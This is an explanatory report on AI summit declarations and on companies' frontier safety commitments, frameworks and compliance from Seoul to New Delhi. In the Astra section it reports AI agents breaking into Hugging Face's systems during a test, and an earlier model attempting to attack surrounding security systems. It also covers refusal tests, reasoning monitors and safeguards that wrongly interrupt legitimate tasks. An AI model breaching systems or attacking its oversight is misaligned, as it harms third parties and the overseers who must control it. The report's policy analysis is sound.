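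A spokesperson explained the British government's position to the BBC, saying that it agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords five months later, gave the same reasons in almost the same words. She also noted that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

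Both complaints have some basis in the text. The signatories wanted better coordination of AI governance but did not work out which institution should do what, and in a footnote they limited the statement to civil uses of AI. According to the footnote, though, previous summits had taken the same approach, and Britain had endorsed their declarations. A government that finds a text too vague can decline to sign it, or sign it and press for more. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

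Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The prime minister's spokesperson said Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position", and a government source denied that Britain was trying to win American favour, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reported, so one has to infer them from Vice-President JD Vance's remarks at the summit. He told delegates that too much regulation could hold back the AI industry, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. He also warned governments against partnerships with suppliers from authoritarian states, which DW connected with cheap Chinese AI models. Neither remark was about a particular sentence in the statement, but the Trump administration might have disliked several things in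 it, including the UN dialogue, warnings about market concentration and references to gender equality.

If this reading is right, the two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more definite wording on governance and security, while the United States was wary of rules in general. No single change to the text would have been certain to persuade both.

### Why both could endorse the New Delhi text

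A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Its wording plausibly explains why the United States did so. It doesn't mention the UN, human rights law, market concentration or gender equality. The governments instead emphasise national sovereignty and voluntary measures by industry, which fits what Vance had said in Paris. China's endorsement cannot have made it impossible for the United States to sign, because the United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

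Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The declaration is no clearer on global governance, and on security the governments observed only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. If these concerns had decided Britain's refusal in 2025, it should have refused again. Perhaps its standards changed, or it valued good relations with India more than the wording. Britain has also taken the same side as the United States at every summit so far, which is consistent with the suspicion that it followed the United States in Paris but does not prove it.

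The Belgrade list of endorsers includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it.

### Did governments buy wider support with weaker text?

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of countries endorsing the declaration tripled, and the references to catastrophic risk disappeared. The organisers may have removed whatever they thought some governments would object to.

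The number of signatories is not good evidence that weaker wording on risk attracted more support. Britain invited only 27 other countries to Bletchley, and all of them endorsed the declaration. More might have done so if they had been there. France and India invited many more countries, so their lists would probably have been longer whatever the wording. Weaker wording did not guarantee support either. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, although it contained far less about severe risks than the Seoul ministers' statement.

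Drafts are better evidence, because they show what governments gave up. The EU's member states voted unanimously by written procedure to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February, four days before the summit began, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The next day's draft, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), already makes no mention of severe risks. One sentence was weakened later. In the draft, the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only took note of discussions in other international forums. This looks like a concession, although it did not persuade the United States or Britain to sign.

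The New Delhi Declaration changed even less at the end. A revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. The declaration was expected on Friday and appeared late on Saturday, but the delay hardly changed the wording. India may have softened the text earlier to satisfy reluctant governments. It may also never have intended to say much about frontier risk, since it had chosen development and inclusion as the summit's subject. Both could be true. The evidence shows that a very wide range of governments accepted a text this mild, but not that any particular government demanded the omission of safety.

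Supporters of the New Delhi approach can also reply that a declaration is not weaker just because it contains less about extreme risk. Access and development may be the most urgent AI questions for a government that has no frontier developer and too little computing power to train large models. The National cites an International Monetary Fund warning that unequal access to chips, data and infrastructure could widen the gaps between countries. Leaving most of the world without useful AI would also be a harm, and governments do not need to connect it with safety to justify their concern.

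This is a good argument for the choice of subject, and governments at the first summits accepted part of it. Those at Bletchley wanted to help developing countries build their own capacity, and the ministers in Seoul discussed access and education at length. But the argument does not excuse the weak verbs, because poorer countries had as much reason to want firm promises on access as others had to want them on risk. The New Delhi Declaration is almost as vague about access as about security. It specifies no sum of money, no amount of computing power and no date by which countries without AI resources should have more of them.

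The Seoul ministers dealt with biological weapons and digital divides in one document, so governments did not have to choose between the two. Many developing countries endorsed it, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The ministers gave up China's endorsement, and possibly that of other governments that were not invited.

### What became of the shared thresholds

The Seoul ministers' plan on thresholds is a good test of whether a declaration leads to anything, because it had a specific product and a deadline. A threshold here is the point at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. To set one, officials and experts would first define a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They would then need to find a way to measure it with the model's safeguards removed, and to agree on what result is too dangerous.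 Governments could then judge models from any country by the same standard.

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds and define the relevant capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They did not promise to complete all of this. They also did not say what a government should do once a model crossed a threshold, so a finished proposal would have set a common measure and left the consequences to be decided later.

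Accounts of the plan made it sound firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations "commit to work together". Computer Weekly wrote in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the governments were setting "red lines". Readers could reasonably have expected agreed limits within a year, but the ministers had never promised that.

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, so it neither adopts a proposal nor explains a delay. The signatories referred in general terms to the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not mention the ministers' own plan.

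Governments worked together on AI governance before the Paris summit. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, officials from India and France, describe a working group they co-chaired, in which 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met over seven months. The group looked for points of consensus on which to base a map of the whole field, from technical standards to safety frameworks. Such a map can show where different rules overlap, but it does not set how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must act. Even the modest reference to mapping in the draft Paris statement was left out of the final version.

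The governments again left thresholds out of their declaration in New Delhi, as the signatories of the Paris Call did later. Officials and safety institutes may still have worked on the question elsewhere, since the ministers had asked for proposals, not a passage in the next declaration. But the governments never reported on the plan in a summit declaration, and the summits have no secretariat to remind them.

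This silence is probably due mainly to the change of host and theme and to the new American government's hostility to regulation. The task was also hard. The ministers admitted that they needed more data on some of the risks, and a threshold set too low would burden harmless models, while one set too high would take effect too late. These difficulties could justify a missed deadline, but the governments could have explained this in Paris and set a new one.

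Companies agreed at Seoul to set risk thresholds for their own models. Without a common standard from governments, each company could decide for itself what counted as an intolerable risk.

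## What AI companies promised at the summits

The companies that accepted the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining their thresholds and how they will assess and limit severe risks from their frontier models. In New Delhi 21 months later, several of the same companies made milder promises about usage statistics and languages.

### Who accepted the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. According to MLex (2025), four more had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

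| Headquarters | First signatories, May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

### The eight clauses

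*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the online archive AGORA holds in full, groups eight numbered clauses under three "outcomes". Companies are to manage risks effectively (clauses I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI) and be suitably open with outsiders (VII and VIII).

| Clause | What each company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, and to consider the results of outside evaluations | Whether to assess risks before and during training, and which outside results to consider ("as appropriate") |
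| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them with examples, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie, after input from "trusted actors" such as its home government |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
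| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to contribute to good practice and standards | How much to invest |
| VI | To keep to clauses I to V and assign people and resources to them | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | To report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and to share confidential details with trusted actors | What to withhold because disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information |
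| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to the framework | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

Clause II matters most, since clauses III and IV depend on its thresholds. These concern risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a model with a dangerous capability can still be acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Companies may define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. They agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not agree on who should be able to do this.

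In clause IV the companies promised, "in the extreme", not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise in the UK government's announcement but said regulation would have to accompany it. He had good reason to be cautious, because a company that had spent heavily on a model would have to judge its own safeguards inadequate, and the commitments give no outsider the power to overrule its decision. The promise still has some value, since a company that carries on is in effect claiming to have kept the risk below a published threshold. Critics can then ask for the evidence, although clause VII allows the company to keep some of it confidential.

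The definition of frontier AI also limits the commitments to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess. Older models can also drop out of the definition without becoming any less dangerous.

Alongside the eight clauses, the companies affirmed a list of good practices. They would have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The companies attached no measure or date to any of these practices. The only deadline in the commitments required each company to publish its framework by the Paris summit.

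Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. A revision that weakens a framework is therefore not in itself a breach.

### From threat to decision

The research non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has since compared them in a series of reports. The latest, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

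The frameworks follow a similar logic. For biological weapons, for example, one of the threats they most often cover, a company first describes a plausible route to harm, such as a person with little training using a model to make a known pathogen. It sets a threshold at the capability level that would seriously help this person. It then tests the model, using methods such as an "uplift trial", which measures how much the model helps novices. If the model is near or above the threshold, the company tightens security around the weights and restricts what users can get from the model. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

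The other common threats are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can manage. Some companies also list models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. The main risks in Cohere's framework are quite different and include child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code.

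All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine describe conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven say how they will try to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. This gap is serious because a company that underestimates a model's capabilities will not apply the safeguards it has promised for more dangerous models.

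OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company can reduce this danger. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it do more. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and human experts can then investigate further.

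Even companies that worry about the same threat define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's threshold, in the version METR compared, was significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's is similar, but it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. These baselines could lead to different decisions about the same model. If several rival models already gave the same help, Meta could conclude that its own did not uniquely enable an attack, while OpenAI would still compare the model with the tools of 2021.

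OpenAI may also lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

When the Seoul commitments came out, Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for "interoperable" thresholds so that different countries and companies could work together on safety. The twelve frameworks share a structure and vocabulary, but their thresholds are not yet interoperable in this sense.

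### Parallel promises by Chinese companies

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not among the twenty Seoul signatories, but Chinese companies have made their own AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks and related research, includes a Carnegie article on how the Chinese commitments "mirror" those made in Seoul. The article's title describes DeepSeek and other Chinese firms as converging with Western companies on AI promises.

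The similarity matters most if it extends to thresholds, halting and publication. A company can test its models and guard them well without telling outsiders when it would stop. None of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison came from a Chinese company, although three Chinese companies had signed at Seoul. Chinese developers may have internal rules that serve the same purpose, but outsiders cannot hold them to unpublished rules.

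### A threshold in practice: OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to apply the highest level of its framework for the first time. The case shows that a company still has a lot to decide after setting a threshold.

#### What the framework required

OpenAI tracks risks of "severe harm" in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model could cause harm inside the company or after being stolen.

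A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human intervention, unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems. (Such an attack is called a "zero-day exploit" because the system's makers have had no time to repair the flaw.) The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

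In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

#### What OpenAI decided

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

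OpenAI already had another reason to slow down. Some weeks earlier, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical status. The company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. These measures cannot all be credited to the framework, since the break-in might have led to similar ones without it.

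The large training run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but its training data might have included some of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

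The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but these published examples cover only a few. OpenAI seems to have preferred to classify the model too high rather than too low, which is sensible when a mistake could be so harmful.

OpenAI then concluded that it could release Astra, because the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use its advanced cybersecurity abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other systems would monitor for misuse that the model failed to refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI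 designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in, so it mainly covers a kind of failure the company already knew about.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

#### Did OpenAI do what it had promised?

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and resumed its largest run shortly before it declared the model Critical. On a strict reading, OpenAI's framework required a complete halt until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only when it had confirmed the model's status, and that its new requirements were in place by then. The framework's wording on models "forecasted to reach" Critical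 slightly weakens this reply, because OpenAI wanted additional safeguards for those models too, though it did not clearly extend the halt to them.

It is less clear whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. On 18 August OpenAI still described the revision of its framework as future work, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the existing thresholds. It said safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. But the September announcement gave no minimum refusal rate or other pass mark, so readers could not tell whether 91.5 per cent was enough. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card, a technical report due at the model's launch.

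AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the standard for High models on the same grounds, arguing that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" could describe the right safeguards for any level of danger. OpenAI used almost the same phrase to justify releasing a Critical model.

#### Who could check the decision

Most of the checks in OpenAI's framework are internal. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

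Independent testers rely on OpenAI for access. The company brings them in if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. On 7 August it said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on Astra. They can find things the company has missed, but they have no vote under the framework. This is compatible with the Seoul commitments, since clause VIII only requires a company to explain what part outsiders play.

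California and the EU now have their own requirements, and OpenAI published a separate document for these in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Because OpenAI had published a definition of its Critical threshold, it had to say whether Astra met it, and it did so before the release. Outsiders could then compare the company's conduct with its written promise, although the promise was too vague for them to tell for certain whether OpenAI had kept it.

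### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The commitments do not require any company to delay or withhold a model.

*The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven signatories. Seven had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Carnegie India's essays on the summits count thirteen developers, so this list is probably incomplete.

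#### Usage statistics

The companies are to publish their usage statistics by the next AI summit, either directly or by contributing to international projects, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). They will first combine the anonymised data and sort them into categories. The results should help governments see which jobs and skills AI is changing.

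Companies have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish, so one that has published nothing since February 2026 is not yet late. Checking whether a company has published something by then is easy, but judging whether the statistics are useful will be harder. The report mentions no minimum amount of detail or common set of categories. If one company sorts its data by occupation and another by type of task, a labour ministry will struggle to combine them. Outsiders also can't inspect the private conversations behind the figures, so they will need a clear account of each company's methods.

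#### Tests in more languages

The companies also promised to test their systems in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and to work with local partners on tests for under-represented ones. They can choose the languages, tests and systems. ThePrint's report mentions no minimum number of languages, deadline or duty to publish the results, so a company could do very little and still claim to have kept this promise. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local groups on data and benchmarks. This could produce better tests, but the companies decide how much work to do.

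In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues welcomed the promise as "a massive step forward" but feared that it could become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research review that found that existing tests barely cover many languages, and that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that translating English tests is not enough. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated set of medical questions might leave out what Indian patients most need to know. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project avoided this problem by developing a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who could explain which terms patients use and how long an answer they want. Bhatia and colleagues want such local involvement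 to become normal, with independent evaluators and regularly published results. Without published results, nobody outside a company could tell whether its systems had improved in a particular language.

#### A different kind of promise

The New Delhi commitments drew mixed reactions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of these topics had reached the official outcome.

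Brakel's criticism is fair, but the New Delhi commitments address a gap in the information available to governments. Seoul's signatories agreed to report on severe risks, but not on who uses their systems or how well those systems work in Hindi or Tagalog. The usage promise is easier to check than Seoul's promise to stop, because it requires a publication by a known date rather than a judgement about risk. It is also easier to keep, because publishing statistics costs a company far less than holding back a model.

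## Whether the companies kept their promises

Every company that accepted the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company did so, but judging how good its framework is takes more work, and outsiders seldom see enough to know whether the company follows it.

### Who published a framework

METR listed eleven frameworks in an early version of its public index, apparently from within a few weeks of the Paris summit, and marked xAI's as a draft. By March 2025, METR (2025) had added Nvidia's, bringing the count to twelve, and it counted the same twelve in December.

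| Publication | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind |
| Between Seoul and roughly the Paris deadline | Naver, Magic, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft in February 2025, final version in August) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A narrower document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

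Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework for severe risks. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists these two documents separately from the twelve frameworks, though it has also described them as responses to the Seoul commitments.

The six companies in the last row had accepted a deadline for publishing a framework. They might say that they have fallen too far behind for the commitments to apply to their models, but Cohere and Naver, which are not among the leading developers either, published frameworks. The commitments include no procedure for dealing with a company that misses the deadline.

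The Seoul summit probably led some companies to publish their safety frameworks. The first three came out before the summit, but nine more followed within ten months of it, and xAI released its draft in the month of the deadline. Some of these companies had another reason to write a framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the EU was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI that would require signatories to adopt a similar one. However, the draft code only required them to make it available to the EU's AI Office, so the Seoul deadline better explains why companies made theirs public.

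### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks all twelve frameworks for this on behalf of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It uses 65 weighted criteria, based on an earlier proposal to adapt the methods of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI.

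The criteria cover four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers finding possible harms and working out how they might happen. Risk analysis covers how much risk a company would accept and how it would measure that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it addressed in an exemplary way, with five possible scores in between. Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

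| Company (scores in per cent) | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
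| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

These scores are very low, but the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet. They calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

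Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the best provisions together score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies know what these look like, but they have mostly not adopted them, or at least have not said so. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to put a reliable number on the chance that a model helps to cause a catastrophe.

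The frameworks are clearest on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent. They are much weaker on measures to show that a model is safe from loss of control, where the median score was 6 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover kinds of risk it had not listed in advance. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference.

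#### An example: the promise to stop

One criterion closely matches the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. The researchers asked whether each company had a clear policy to put development on hold if its safeguards fell short, until it had adequate ones. Four companies shared the highest score, 50 per cent, for rather different promises:

- OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model at its Critical threshold, but did not discuss withdrawing one already in use.
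- Anthropic, in the version of its policy then in force, would pause the training of more capable models and withdraw a model as a last resort. Its wording on deployed models was weaker.
- Meta would stop if it could not reduce the risk, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack.
- xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

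The other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less.

It is debatable whether xAI deserved the same score as OpenAI. xAI promised that it "may" shut a system down, and nothing it did could break that promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, but the framework is not among the eight in which METR found conditions for halting development. Which companies have promised to stop therefore depends on how firm a statement must be to count as a promise.

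Stelling and colleagues found this problem throughout the frameworks. Companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing their most important choices, leave final decisions to senior executives and often promise to develop safeguards later. This is understandable because nobody knows exactly what future models will be able to do, but outsiders cannot predict from such wording what a company will do or easily tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

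#### Revisions that weakened the wording

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model.

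The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of these changes. The lack of justification is harder to reconcile with the commitments than the weaker wording is. The researchers add that a company may simplify its public document while improving its practice, or the reverse.

This uncertainty applies to all the scores. They are based on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly, and a careless one may do well if its framework is well drafted. The researchers also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model. The ranking also depends on what is measured. The researchers placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as published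 safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study still has some value as an assessment of what companies have promised.

### An earlier set of promises, to the White House

Research on some older commitments comes closer to examining what companies did. In July 2023 seven companies, all of which later signed at Seoul, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on these commitments.

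The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point for an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest.

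The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues found a particularly large gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and the other companies. The six members averaged 74.4 per cent and the ten others 40.7 per cent.

Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports on carrying out such commitments. But the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have more money and staff for this work than most of the others. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong to the forum and scored 36.7 per cent. This suggests that signing early was not enough to ensure a high score, although one company is weak evidence.

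The researchers scored companies on what they disclosed, so some of the scores are misleading. Eleven companies received no points for protecting their model weights, but some may have had good protection without disclosing it, since companies often keep security measures private. Fourteen received full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

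Ten of the sixteen companies also signed at Seoul, but their scores do not measure whether they kept the Seoul commitments, because the promises were different and the evidence stops six weeks before the Paris deadline. The study shows how far companies can diverge after making the same promises to the same government. It also supports a proposal for later summits from Wang and colleagues, who want companies to report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and whether they would have done the same anyway. Scores based on existing documents cannot show whether they would have.

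### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in late March 2025 and called it state of the art on a wide range of tests. It did not publish a model card with it, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the company's announcement did not mention safety.

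Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for all significant new models more powerful than the existing frontier. At Seoul it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. When Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was missing, people had been using the model for about two weeks.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, according to a Fortune report quoted in Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. One governance expert called the card "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. In it, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level, TIME reported. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

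In August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter about the release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI (2025) organised the letter and addressed it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they asked it to clarify what it meant by "deployment" and how it worked with government testers, and to give a timeline for publishing safety evaluations.

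Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and a "diverse group of external experts", including the safety organisation Apollo Research.

The lawmakers' case is weaker on timing. In the Seoul commitments, the governments and companies did not specify when a company must publish its findings about a model, so Google could argue that a report published five weeks after release still counted. This is a poor defence in practice, because if the tests had revealed a serious danger, the public would have learned of it only after weeks of use.

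The lawmakers had a better case on outside testing. Signatories promised to explain how outsiders help to assess their models' risks. Google did not do this when it released the model or when it published the longer document, and it had earlier not answered a journalist's question about government testing. Its reply in August gave part of the explanation, but this would remove the underlying worry only if the testers had the model before the public did.

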